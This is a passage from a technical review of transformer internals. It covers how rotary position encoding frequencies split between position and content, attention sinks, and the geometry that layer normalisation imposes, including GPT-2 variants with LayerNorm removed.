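Barbero and colleagues studied how Gemma 7B, a Google model with 128 pairs per head, uses the different speeds. They measured the average length of each pair's part of the queries and keys over ten quotations from Shakespeare. In every layer, the slow pairs were much longer on average than the fast ones. The corresponding coordinates of the values showed no such pattern.

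A few heads depended on the fastest pairs, and these heads attended purely by position. In the first layer, head 5 attends to the token itself and head 8 to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues prove that RoPE can make such a head as sharp as desired. Give every token the same key, and let the query be that key turned back by one token's rotation. After RoPE, the query at position *i* coincides with the key at position *i* − 1. In the four-coordinate example the scores become:

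| Distance in tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.54 | 2.00 | 1.54 | 1.96 |

The token seven places back scores nearly as high because the fast pair has almost completed a turn. Adding pairs with other speeds would lower its score, and larger weights would widen all the gaps between scores. A head with no position encoding can't favour one position over another in a text that repeats a single token, because all the copies have the same key. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) finds the same link in a Llama model, where attention to the previous token correlates at 0.68 with reliance on high frequencies.

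Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow pairs carry content, since a match between two words should count wherever the words are. Some heads use both fast and slow pairs. One Gemma head makes a token attend to the token just before it if that token is an apostrophe. It uses fast pairs to locate the previous token, and it seems to use a slow pair to attend to the start token when there is no apostrophe. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) tests the idea more directly by restricting which frequencies a one-head transformer can use. The available frequencies determine which tasks the head can do, and low frequencies are enough for tasks that depend on content.

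The length of a pair only sets an upper limit on its contribution to the score. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, measured the size of the contribution in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With random weights, all the frequencies contributed about equally. After training, most of the contribution came from a limited range of low frequencies, which was much the same for general instructions and mathematics problems. Training therefore determines the relative sizes of the circles that rotary encoding imposes.

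RoPE itself seems to favour this concentration. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) compares two 124-million-parameter models trained on the same web text. The RoPE model used only a few frequencies heavily. The other model, whose encoding keeps content and position separate, used a much wider range, including the high frequencies in every layer except the first. The training text alone therefore can't explain why RoPE models rely on so few frequencies.

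### What the largest coordinates do

Some coordinates of the queries and keys are far larger than the rest, and researchers disagree about their function. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) looked for coordinates more than five times the average size for their head. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and other RoPE models, these large coordinates occur in the queries and keys but not the values, and in similar places across heads. They aren't concentrated this way in GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo, which don't use RoPE.

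GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX differ in size and layer design as well as in RoPE. This weakens the comparison by Jin and colleagues, who present the two models as a controlled pair that differs only in RoPE. The contrast across more than a dozen model families is better evidence that RoPE is involved.

Jin and colleagues tested what the large coordinates do by replacing them with an average value while the model was reading the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76.9% to 4.0%, and accuracy at finding a number hidden in a short prompt fell from 100% to 9%. Accuracy on simple facts about cities, which the model can recall without help from the prompt, fell only from 99.4% to 88.2%. Changing the smallest coordinates had almost no effect. They conclude that the large coordinates mainly carry meaning from the prompt, not position.

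That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Accuracy at judging whether a film review was favourable fell to 11%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so the model must mostly have stopped producing usable answers. The control is also weak, because the smallest coordinates contribute little to any attention score. The experiment shows that attention to the prompt fails without the large coordinates, but not whether they carry content, position or both.

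Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, explains them by position. The explanation starts from the contribution of one pair to the score at distance *p*,

$$|q_r|\,|k_r|\cos(\phi_r+\omega_r p)$$

where φ*ᵣ* is the angle between the average query and the average key. A head that attends to nearby tokens combines several waves, and these can come back into step at a large distance and raise the score of an irrelevant token. A large, slow pair can prevent this if its contribution falls with distance and doesn't return to its starting value within the context, the longest text the model handles.

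The pair must therefore take longer than the whole context to complete a turn. If it turns through an angle *A* over the context, the query must also start at least *A*/2 short of the direction opposite the key, or the contribution will climb back above its starting value before the context ends.

| Model | Pairs slow enough | Large pairs that are slow enough | Large pairs that also meet the angle rule |
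|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 97% | 88% |
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | 95% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 92% | 66% |

Many of the exceptions miss the angle rule by less than 6 degrees. In one head of Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, Jonasson removed the largest pair from the calculation. This raised the scores of all tokens up to about 50 positions away by a similar amount, so after softmax their attention weights relative to each other barely changed. Some more distant tokens would have gained attention.

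The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "slow" covers very different amounts of rotation. Phi-1's large pair turns through 117 degrees over the model's 2,048-token context, enough to change its contribution greatly. The slowest pair in Llama 2 turns through only 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens, which makes it much better suited to comparing content. Wu and colleagues point out that even a very slow pair still makes the score depend on distance, so low frequencies can't be purely semantic.

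### The influence of training length

One way to separate content from position is to stop a pair's rotation without deleting the pair. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Shi, Yin and Li, 2026) compared the effects of these two changes on attention at every frequency in Qwen3-4B. For the slowest pairs, deletion could change attention substantially, but stopping the rotation usually changed it much less, so these pairs mostly compare content. From a certain middle-to-low frequency upward, stopping the rotation mattered about as much as deletion, so those pairs depend on position. Many heads use both kinds of pair.

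The dividing frequency depends on the length of the training texts. Shi and colleagues trained models of 380 million parameters with different settings and found the band with the strongest dependence on position:

| Training length | Base | Period of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 10,000 | 2,650–3,533 |
| 2,048 | 1,000,000 | 2,650–4,080 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | about 6,283 |

Changing the rotary base alters how fast each pair of dimensions rotates, yet training selects pairs with nearly the same period, measured in tokens. Doubling the training length roughly doubles that period. In each case, the selected pairs complete between half and about three-quarters of a turn over a full training text.

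Wu and colleagues offer a theory of why this might happen. A pair's contribution starts to reverse after half a turn, so the pair can rank distances unambiguously only within that range. If the relevant tokens lie up to *W* tokens back, the fastest pair that avoids ambiguity rotates at π/*W* radians per token, and they prove that this speed also separates the distances best on average. The result depends on ruling out faster pairs, but a head could still use those by combining several of them.

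A test of the rule used artificial sequences of 4,096 numbers, in which each block of *B* numbers shared a hidden value. A small attention-only network always had to recall the number 16 places back, while *B* varied from 32 to 2,048. The average frequency the network used fell as the blocks grew, and the best fit was 3.02/*B*, close to the predicted π/*B*. In this experiment, the block length in the data determined which of the imposed circles the network enlarged.

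### Changing the circles

If the slowest pairs mostly compare content, stopping their rotation should do little harm. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch with Gemma 2B's design and a context of 8,000 tokens.

| Pairs that rotate | Perplexity on the Wiki dataset |
|---|---|
| All | 4.463 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 |
| None | 4.859 |

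Stopping the rotation of the slowest quarter of the pairs gave the best result, but the top three figures are too close to rank. Rotating only the fastest quarter, with periods of up to about 60 tokens, gave five-sixths of the benefit of rotating all the pairs. Most of RoPE's benefit in this experiment therefore doesn't require the long, slow arcs.

In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) made the rotation speeds learnable by adding one learned number per pair, shared by all heads and layers. They trained models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The fast pairs stayed near their usual speeds, and the slowest almost stopped rotating. At the largest size, ordinary RoPE needed 3.4% more computation to reach the same prediction error.

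One pair in these models developed a large effect that depended almost entirely on position. Its period was about 2.2 times the training length at all four model sizes and at training lengths of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. Over a full text, a key therefore turns through about 163 degrees in that pair, just under a semicircle, and the pair's contribution falls steadily with distance. Wu and colleagues' rule gives almost the same period if the relevant distances span the whole text, since a speed of π/*W* means a period of 2*W*.

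Ordinary RoPE models trained at the same scale had no single dominant pair and spread their position signal over several. Training therefore favours the semicircle only when the speeds can change. The speed values also matter, since a new model with speeds fixed at the values from an earlier run achieved 64% of the improvement. Stopping the slowest quarter of the rotations achieved 10%. Karypis and colleagues got the best results when all heads shared the same speeds. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that each head should have its own speeds because heads attend over windows of different widths and wider windows need lower frequencies.

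When Shi and colleagues stopped the rotation of the band tied to training length in a finished model, average accuracy on retrieval tasks fell from 27.7% to 21.6%. But a model trained without that band or any slower rotation scored 30.2%, so the drop came from the finished model's reliance on the band rather than a general need for it.

The models trained without the band also did better on long texts. In one test, after training on texts of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model found a hidden item in texts of 4,096 tokens 11% of the time. A model that kept the band but stopped the slower pairs scored 12%, and one that stopped the band as well scored 83%. Performance was still erratic at some lengths, including around 3,000 tokens, so a full explanation must involve more than the band.

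### Turning the planes and breaking the symmetry

RoPE rotates coordinates in pairs, which are either neighbours or half the head dimension apart, depending on the software. The choice of pairing doesn't restrict the possible curves. *A Circular Argument* (van de Geijn, Lüddecke and colleagues, 2025) proves that any scheme that rotates queries and keys steadily along a one-dimensional sequence is equivalent to RoPE with suitable rotation speeds. Every such rotation breaks down into rotations of separate planes, and the query and key matrices can learn to line up their outputs with those planes.

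This makes the results in Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding*, surprising. They mix groups of four coordinates with a fixed orthogonal matrix *Q*, rotate them, and mix them back. The score becomes

$$q^\top Q^\top R\,Q\,k=(Qq)^\top R\,(Qk)$$

so the query and key matrices could absorb *Q* and reproduce it with ordinary rotations. Yet the average benchmark score of their model with 1.3 billion parameters rose from 53.4 to 55.7 with a base of 500,000. A random orthogonal matrix lowered the average in another test from 52.5 to 37.9, although the same algebra applies to it. The differences must come from how training proceeded or from the implementation, because the possible curves are the same.

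Van de Geijn and colleagues also asked whether scores need to depend only on relative position. They tested image models, in which each patch has a horizontal and a vertical position. In their Spherical RoPE, the order in which the horizontal and vertical rotations are applied changes the result, so scores no longer depend only on relative position. Models using it learned as well as, or better than, models that kept this property. A version that kept the property but rotated all pairs at one speed did worse than the other rotary methods, so in vision a range of speeds seems to matter more than exact dependence on relative position.

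The result may not carry over to language, where texts vary far more in length than images in a standard test. But language models don't have the full symmetry either, because of the causal mask.

RoPE remains common in new open-weight models. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek's 2026 model among those that use it. RoPE is no longer universal, since Kimi K3's global layers don't use it.

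### Circles that never close

Jerad and colleagues show that RoPE's circular curves let a model count in cycles, for example to tell odd positions from even ones, only if the circles repeat after a whole number of tokens. With such circles, a transformer of fixed numerical precision can recognise exactly the patterns that can be described in a logic with two kinds of test: whether something occurred earlier, and what remainder a position leaves when divided by a fixed number.

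Ordinary RoPE doesn't produce circles of this kind. At 1 radian per token, a key comes within about one degree of its starting direction after 44 tokens, but it never returns to it exactly. Jerad and colleagues prove that, with such rotations, a head can attend to the token a fixed number of positions back only while the gap between scores is large enough for the model's numerical precision.

They then trained small transformers to classify strings of letters and tested them on longer ones. Models with rotations built to repeat learned to recognise strings of even length. Ordinary RoPE failed at this task at every base they tried. It did better than no encoding at six of seven bases when the model had to check the last letter, but worse at every base when it had to check the first letter or find "ab" anywhere in the string. A circle in rotated keys is therefore poor evidence of modular arithmetic,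 and the rotation can hurt performance when distance is irrelevant.

### Attention sinks and the unrotated first token

Many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is, which makes it an attention sink. In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue that sinks act as reference points for the other tokens and that the position encoding determines their arrangement. They describe one central reference point in models with standard RoPE, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma. They find several weaker ones in Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2, which they say use scaled RoPE, and one at each end of the text in BERT.

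Their explanation for the central point is that RoPE rotates the first token by zero degrees, which gives it a computational advantage. But under RoPE, position affects attention scores only through the distance between tokens. Adding 1,000 to every position number would rotate the first token too, yet leave every score unchanged. Scaled RoPE also rotates the first token by zero degrees, so this property can't explain why the arrangement differs between the two groups.

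The models in the comparison also differ in more than their encoding. BERT has no causal mask, and it marks both ends of a text with special tokens. GPT-2 has a learned position table like BERT's, but has a causal mask and tends to attend to the first token. This suggests that the mask matters more than the encoding for where the sink forms, though the encoding may affect how many other tokens also act as sinks.

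Wertheimer and colleagues explain attention sinks without needing a special angle. In the RoPE models they studied, a head's queries and keys form separate clusters pointing in roughly opposed directions, so most scores are negative. The first token's key is unusually short, so its score is near zero and therefore above the others. Jonasson saw something similar in the Phi-1 head. In its largest pair, out of more than 800 keys, only those of the start-of-text marker and the first line break had a positive inner product with the average query. Both keys were close to the origin, and both tokens were sinks.

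RoPE affects sinks when a text is longer than those in training. The slowly rotating pairs of coordinates then turn further than they did in training, and the clusters of queries and keys spread out and overlap. Some ordinary keys get positive scores by accident, so a key near the origin no longer reliably has the highest score. Wertheimer and colleagues avoided much of this by rotating only some of the coordinates, all at high speed. The clusters in the rotated coordinates then reach their full spread within the training length, while those in the unrotated coordinates stay apart. In models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, this improved performance on long texts without further training.

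## Layer normalisation, the sphere, and models with normalisation removed

RoPE acts only on queries and keys. Layer normalisation affects more of the model, because every attention and feed-forward layer receives normalised input. Whatever the weights are, normalisation places these inputs on an ellipsoid, but an ellipsoid with hundreds of dimensions can hold almost any arrangement of points. On its own, normalisation can bend a straight line into at most half a circle. GPT-2 models work almost as well after researchers remove it.

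### From a vector to a point on a sphere

LayerNorm turns a vector *x* with *d* coordinates into

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates, **1** is the vector of all ones, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, and Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, both break this formula into simple geometric steps.

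Subtracting the mean from each coordinate of *x* removes μ**1**, the part of *x* that points along **1**, and leaves a vector whose coordinates add up to zero. This projects *x* onto the subspace of all such vectors, which has *d* − 1 dimensions and is perpendicular to **1**.

Dividing by σ then fixes the length. Since σ is the root mean square of the centred coordinates, the centred vector has length σ√*d*, and division leaves √*d*. The result lies on a sphere of radius √*d*. The surface of a sphere has one dimension fewer than the space around it, so this one has *d* − 2. For GPT-2 small, with 768 coordinates, the radius is 27.7 and the surface has 766 dimensions. (Molina calls it a *d* − 1 dimensional sphere, which counts the space and not the surface.)

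The vector (1, 2, 6) has mean 3, so centring it gives (−2, −1, 3), which has a standard deviation of √(14/3), or about 2.16. Dividing by the standard deviation gives (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), whose coordinates add up to zero and whose length is √3.

The learned scale γ stretches each coordinate by its own factor, which turns the sphere into an ellipsoid and tilts the plane it lies in. With a scale of (2, 1, 1), the example becomes (−1.85, −0.46, 1.39). These coordinates no longer sum to zero, but they do if the first is halved. Riechers shows that, in general, the tilted plane is perpendicular to the vector of reciprocals 1/γ. The shift β then moves the ellipsoid away from the origin.

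RMSNorm omits the projection. The root mean square of (1, 2, 6) is about 3.70, and dividing by it gives (0.27, 0.54, 1.62), which also has length √3. RMSNorm doesn't fix the sum of the coordinates, so the output can lie anywhere on a sphere of dimension *d* − 1. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* adds that the ellipsoid for RMSNorm is always centred at the origin, because RMSNorm has no learned shift.

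LayerNorm gives the same output for (1, 2, 6), (11, 12, 16) and (2, 4, 12), because adding a constant to every coordinate or multiplying them all by a positive factor doesn't change the result. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, point out that the learned scale and shift can't restore a token's original mean and standard deviation. The same scale and shift apply to every token, but the mean and standard deviation differ between tokens.

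In practice, the points lie slightly inside the ellipsoid. Software adds a small constant, usually 0.00001, to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. If the coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.02, a common size for starting weights, the output is 1.2% too short. For the much longer vectors in a trained model, the difference is negligible.

### A warning for small models

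With three coordinates, the surface has *d* − 2 = 1 dimension, so every output lies on a circle, or on an ellipse after scaling. Molina illustrates LayerNorm with random points in three dimensions, which form a ring after normalisation. A circle in a toy model of width three is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything cyclic. With two coordinates, LayerNorm leaves only two possible outputs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), while RMSNorm produces a circle.

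The order of the points around the ring can still be informative, because random inputs land on it in random order. LayerNorm may also contribute to the computation in such models. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) cites toy models by Winsor in which LayerNorm is the only nonlinear step.

The warning doesn't apply to models of ordinary width. The sphere in GPT-2 small has 766 dimensions, and LayerNorm does not cause points to gather on a one-dimensional ring within it.

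### Which vectors are on the sphere

In a pre-norm model, only the normalised copies of the residual stream vectors lie on an ellipsoid. In GPT-2, the stream vectors themselves grow more than a hundredfold in length from the bottom layer to the top. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3-8B, and found that the stream vectors grew longer through the layers and varied widely in length. Normalisation reduced the standard deviation of their lengths by a factor of 10 to 100.

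Molina describes a transformer as moving word particles along the surface of a sphere. This fits the normalised copies of the residual stream, although each layer's own scale and shift turn the sphere into a different ellipsoid. Between normalisations, the residual stream can move anywhere in the space.

Each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, so as the stream grows, a vector added early makes up a smaller share of what later layers receive. If no layer renewed the position vector that GPT-2 adds at the input, it would make up less than a hundredth of the copy's length by the last layer. Song and Zhong found that the position part of GPT-2's activations remains large, so the layers must keep adding position information to the stream.

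Gupta and colleagues also found that, on average, stream vectors are already almost perpendicular to **1** before normalisation, in models with LayerNorm and in models with RMSNorm. They conclude that subtracting the mean is redundant. Chance alone could explain this near-perpendicularity, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically within about a degree of perpendicular to any fixed direction. As a result, LayerNorm and RMSNorm impose practically the same geometry in large models, even though LayerNorm removes one dimension.

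### Equal lengths without normalisation

High-dimensional vectors often lie close to a sphere with no help from normalisation. The squared length of a random vector is a sum of *d* squares. If the coordinates are independent, the sum grows in proportion to *d* while its random variation grows only as √*d*, so the relative variation shrinks. For normally distributed coordinates with a variance of 1, the lengths are:

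| Coordinates | Average length | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 42% |
| 768 | 27.7 | 2.6% |
| 4,096 | 64.0 | 1.1% |

Nearly constant activation length in a wide model is weak evidence of normalisation, because vectors with many independent coordinates of similar scale have nearly the same length even without it. The coordinates of real activations are not independent, and a few are sometimes very large, so the lengths of real activations can vary more.

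Heimersheim notes that the standard deviation of the components of GPT-2's stream vectors, which is proportional to the vectors' length after centring, doesn't vary much between texts. The exceptions are the vectors for the first token and the end-of-text token, which are much longer. These long vectors could account for some of the wide variation that Gupta and colleagues saw. If one vector in 500 is ten times as long as the others, that alone makes the standard deviation of the lengths about 40% of the typical length.

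When a set of vectors has nearly equal lengths, dividing each one by its length is close to dividing them all by the same number, which resizes the shape they form but doesn't bend it. Normalisation can bend the shape substantially only if the quantity being represented, such as a month or a position, changes the length of the whole vector, and such a quantity usually accounts for a small part of the vector.

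### Half a circle at most

The greatest possible bend follows from a short calculation. Suppose a quantity *t* moves the centred activations along a straight line. Let *a* be the point of the line nearest the origin, at a distance *h*, and let *b* be a vector of length 1 along the line, perpendicular to *a*. Normalisation sends each point to

$$\sqrt d\;\frac{a+tb}{\sqrt{h^2+t^2}}$$

This is a point on the sphere at an angle of arctan(*t*/*h*) from the direction of *a*. All the points lie in the plane that contains *a*, *b* and the origin, so they trace part of a great circle, a circle with the same centre as the sphere. However far the line extends, the angle stays between −90 and 90 degrees, so the line becomes an arc of less than half a circle and can never close or go round several times.

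If a line passes through the origin, normalisation maps all its points on one side of the origin to a single point on the sphere and all those on the other side to the opposite point, so it preserves only the sign of *t*.

*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arctangent to design networks whose residual stream stays on a sphere. The networks keep only the part of each layer's output perpendicular to the stream vector, add it to that vector, and rescale the sum to the vector's original length. In this version of the method, a single layer can turn the vector by at most 90 degrees, however large the layer's output.

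The learned scale and shift can stretch and move the arc but not close it. A second normalisation after the shift can widen the angle the arc spans, because it works from a different centre. For example, a half circle spans about 264 degrees when seen from a point nine-tenths of the way from its centre to the middle of its arc, so a gap remains between its ends.

Activations form a closed loop after normalisation only if they already go round the origin before it. Normalisation can then make the loop rounder. For example, a square path round the origin in a plane becomes a perfect circle if the vectors have no components outside that plane. Normalisation may therefore be the reason a loop is exactly circular, even when it didn't create the loop.

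The arc can also add a second component to a PCA plot. Before normalisation, the points lie on a straight line and have only one component. If they are evenly spaced from *t* = −2*h* to *t* = 2*h*, the arc covers 127 degrees and the second component accounts for about 7% of the variance, so a plot of the first two components shows an arch. Plotting a pre-norm model's residual stream before and after normalisation would therefore show how much of a curve comes from normalisation.

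### Why a bent line is useful to attention

Even a modest bend can help a head that has to pick out one position, because no position in the middle of a straight line can score highest. Molina credits Brody and colleagues with the more general point that attention can't give the highest score to a key that lies within the region spanned by the others. Normalisation avoids this problem by moving every key to the surface of the sphere.

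Take a line with *h* = 1 and a query that points towards *t* = 1. With normalised keys of length 1, the scores are:

| *t* | Angle after normalisation | Score on the straight line | Score after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −45° | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 63° | 2.12 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 79° | 4.24 | 0.83 |

Before normalisation, the point farthest along the line gets the highest score, but after normalisation the score peaks at *t* = 1, as intended. This weakens one objection to storing GPT-2's positions on a straight line, because its attention layers receive the positions only after LayerNorm.

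But the arc is poorly suited to looking back a fixed number of tokens, because its steps are uneven. Moving from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1 turns the vector by 45 degrees, while moving from *t* = 1 to *t* = 2 turns it by only 18. No single rotation therefore moves every position back by the same number of places, as one would on a circle with even steps. The steps are nearly even only close to the middle of the arc.

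### The LayerNorm account of GPT-2's helix

GPT-2's helix is already present in its position table, a set of weights that no LayerNorm has processed. This rules out the proposed explanation that LayerNorm directly bends a line of positions into a helix. Normalising points on a straight line would also produce at most half a turn, whereas the similarity between the table's rows rises and falls repeatedly with distance.

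A more plausible version is that LayerNorm favours a helix during training, because a straight line needs long position vectors, which would make the token's contribution very small after rescaling. Gibson's argument for position vectors of steady length supports this version too.

The roughly steady lengths that Gibson measured after the first 100 positions also fit it. The model doesn't normalise a row of the table before adding it to a token vector, so the architecture doesn't impose this steadiness. High dimension probably doesn't explain it either, because the table of GPT-2 small varies mostly in three dimensions, where random vectors differ greatly in length. But a large vector common to all the rows could make the lengths steadier, so we can't tell from them how close the helix itself is to a sphere.

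Steady length also doesn't require a helix, since 1,024 rows could all have the same length and point in unrelated directions. The LayerNorm argument can explain why the positions stay at a roughly constant distance from the origin, but not why neighbouring positions are close together or why the curve turns at a regular rate. Those features need another cause, such as attention to tokens a fixed distance back or the statistics of text.

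Comparisons between models also show that LayerNorm doesn't reliably produce a helix. BERT normalises the sum of its token and position vectors too, but its position table has no regular waves. GPT-2 XL has LayerNorm in the same places as the smaller GPT-2 models, but its helix is faint. LayerNorm may still contribute to the pressure towards a compact curve.

### Storing a quantity in direction

The same constraint applies to any quantity a model keeps in its residual stream. If the model stored a number as the length of the vector, normalisation would erase it before any layer could read it. A number *t* stored along one direction survives but is compressed. When the rest of the vector has length *h*, the normalised value is proportional to *t*/√(*h*² + *t*²). This ratio is 0.71 at *t* = *h*, 0.98 at *t* = 5*h* and 0.995 at *t* = 10*h*, so large values become hard to tell apart.

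Storing the quantity as an angle, (*r* cos θ, *r* sin θ), avoids the compression because the vector's length stays constant, so equal steps remain equal after normalisation. This is one reason training might produce circles and arcs rather than long lines.

The strength of this reason depends on how much else is in the vector. If the other content has length 10 and the quantity runs from −2 to 2, the normalised points cover an arc of only 11 degrees either side of the middle, which is nearly straight. Normalisation shrinks the quantity by at most 2% relative to its value on a straight line. A model can therefore keep a short number line with little distortion when the stream holds a lot of other content.

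Gibson extends the argument to models that add no position vectors. Such a model might develop its own records of position, sentence number and paragraph number, each in its own set of directions. If each record has constant length, the total length depends only on the content. With a content vector of length 3, a position record of length 4 and a sentence record of length 12, the total length is always √(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13. If the sentence record instead grew from 2 to 20 over the course of the text, the total would rise from about 5.4 to 20.6, and the content's share of it would fall by almost three-quarters. Gibson therefore predicts that training should favour records of constant length, but offers no measurements.

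In a pre-norm model, each layer receives only the vector's direction, but the vector's length determines how easily later layers can turn it. Adding a perpendicular vector half as long turns it by 27 degrees. If the original vector were ten times longer, the same addition would turn it by only 3 degrees. A very long first-token vector therefore keeps its direction through many layers.

### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

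A neighbouring layer could do LayerNorm's mean subtraction, scaling and shifting with its own weights. These operations can stretch, tilt or flatten a shape but can't bend it. Dividing each vector by its own standard deviation is the only nonlinear part of LayerNorm, and it is the part researchers have removed.

Heimersheim replaced layer normalisation in GPT-2 small with division by a constant, the average standard deviation over a few texts. Making the change in every layer at once damaged the model beyond repair. Heimersheim therefore made it gradually while continuing to train the model on web text, starting with the normalisation before the feed-forward parts, then the copies that feed the queries and keys, then those that feed the values, and finally the one before the output. The first token and end-of-text tokens had a separate, larger constant until near the end of this process.

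The best version without LayerNorm took about 600 million tokens of further training. Its loss, the average negative log probability of the correct next token, was 3.000 on the web text, compared with 2.966 for GPT-2 small with LayerNorm and the same extra training. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, the difference was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is like reducing the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

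Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did the same for all four sizes of GPT-2. On held-out web text, the losses were:

| Model | Further training steps | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
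| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

GPT-2 XL's loss increase of about 0.03 means that the model assigns the correct token about 3% less probability on average. Longer training did not eliminate this increase, so normalisation seems to have a small lasting benefit.

The XL model without LayerNorm also had very high losses on a few texts from the Pile. Its average loss on the Pile was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Dividing by a constant works for vectors of familiar lengths but does not limit the size of unusually long ones. When Baroni and colleagues excluded texts containing tokens that never appeared in the web text, the averages differed by only 0.025.

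### The sphere without the rule

Without layer normalisation, nothing forces the inputs to the attention and feed-forward parts onto an ellipsoid. The models still predict text almost as well, so very little of what GPT-2 does can depend on its vectors lying exactly on one.

But the new models still keep their vectors near a sphere. To stabilise the extra training, Baroni and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the standard deviations at different positions towards a common value. Vectors with equal standard deviations have equal lengths after centring, so the penalty encourages the same geometry that LayerNorm had imposed.

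Removing LayerNorm has its clearest effect on the first token. In GPT-2 medium with LayerNorm, that token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times that of other tokens. Without LayerNorm, its length stays between roughly 300 and 500 in every layer. Baroni and colleagues saw this change even in runs without the penalty. With normalisation, a vector can become very long without overwhelming the next layer, because the layer receives only its direction. When the divisor is constant, the layer also receives the vector's length. Training then keeps that length within bounds, so it favours the spherical geometry that normalisation imposes.

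Attention to the first token fell less than the token's loss of length might suggest. The share of heads that place at least 30% of their attention on it fell from 55% to 45%. So a large length isn't necessary for a head to concentrate on the first token, at least in a model that learned to do so with LayerNorm.

### What the removals leave open

Heimersheim measures prediction and performance on a benchmark of everyday reasoning. Baroni and colleagues add vector lengths, attention to the first token, the model's confidence and two methods for tracing outputs back to parts of the network. None of these measurements shows whether a circle or helix is still there, and a model could reach the same loss with a different geometry.

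The position tables of these models are public, so anyone could plot them to see whether the helix is still there. If it is, that would show that the helix can exist without normalisation, but not that it could have formed without it. The table took shape during GPT-2's original training, when LayerNorm was in place, and a few hundred further training steps provide little pressure or time for it to change.

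It would be more informative if a helix disappeared, though the penalty on unequal lengths or the further training might be the cause. Baroni and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 with LayerNorm for the same number of extra steps. Comparing against these copies would help rule out the further training, but not the penalty, because the copies were trained without it.

### Models that never had normalisation

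Training a model from scratch without normalisation avoids the inherited weights. Nabeshima trained toy language models this way in 2024, including one with four layers. For larger models, the main alternative is Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025. It replaces each normalisation with the function tanh(α*x*), applied to every coordinate separately with a learned α. The function is nearly linear for small values and levels off at −1 and 1 for large ones.

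Dynamic Tanh confines the vectors to a cube without requiring them to lie on a sphere. Short vectors keep their relative lengths because the function is almost linear near zero. If all of a vector's coordinates are very large in magnitude, they end up near −1 or 1, which puts the vector near a corner of the cube. Every corner is √*d* from the centre, so the method can still push vectors towards a sphere.

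Dynamic Tanh, which replaces LayerNorm, can't turn a line into a loop. Along a straight line, each coordinate keeps rising, keeps falling or stays constant, and tanh preserves this. A curve whose coordinates never reverse can't return to its starting point. So if the months formed a closed loop in a Dynamic Tanh model, Dynamic Tanh could not have created that loop from a line.

Zhang and colleagues compared the approaches in language models trained from scratch on 6.6 billion tokens. The perplexities on educational web text were:

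| Parameters | LayerNorm (pre-norm) | Dynamic Tanh | Stream held on a sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 billion | 21.56 | 37.29 | 22.40 |
| 0.35 billion | 19.61 | 20.48 | 16.81 |
| 0.77 billion | 17.57 | 17.64 | 16.98 |

Dynamic Tanh was much worse than LayerNorm in the smallest model but nearly equal to it in the largest. Keeping the entire residual stream on a sphere also worked well, so a transformer can learn language with much more or much less spherical geometry than GPT-2 has. The exact ranking is uncertain because each figure comes from one run. On another dataset, the middle-sized LayerNorm model became unstable and finished with a perplexity of 112.

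Zhang and colleagues measured prediction and performance on standard tasks, but not the shapes of activations. Their models use nanoGPT, a small reimplementation of GPT-2 that normally includes a learned position table. If they kept the table, comparing it between the LayerNorm and Dynamic Tanh models would test whether a helix needs normalisation to form. The largest models would give the fairest comparison, since the two versions predict almost equally well at that size. A helix in both would show that LayerNorm isn't necessary, while a helix only in the LayerNorm models would support the argument that LayerNorm favours one.

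### Before or after each layer

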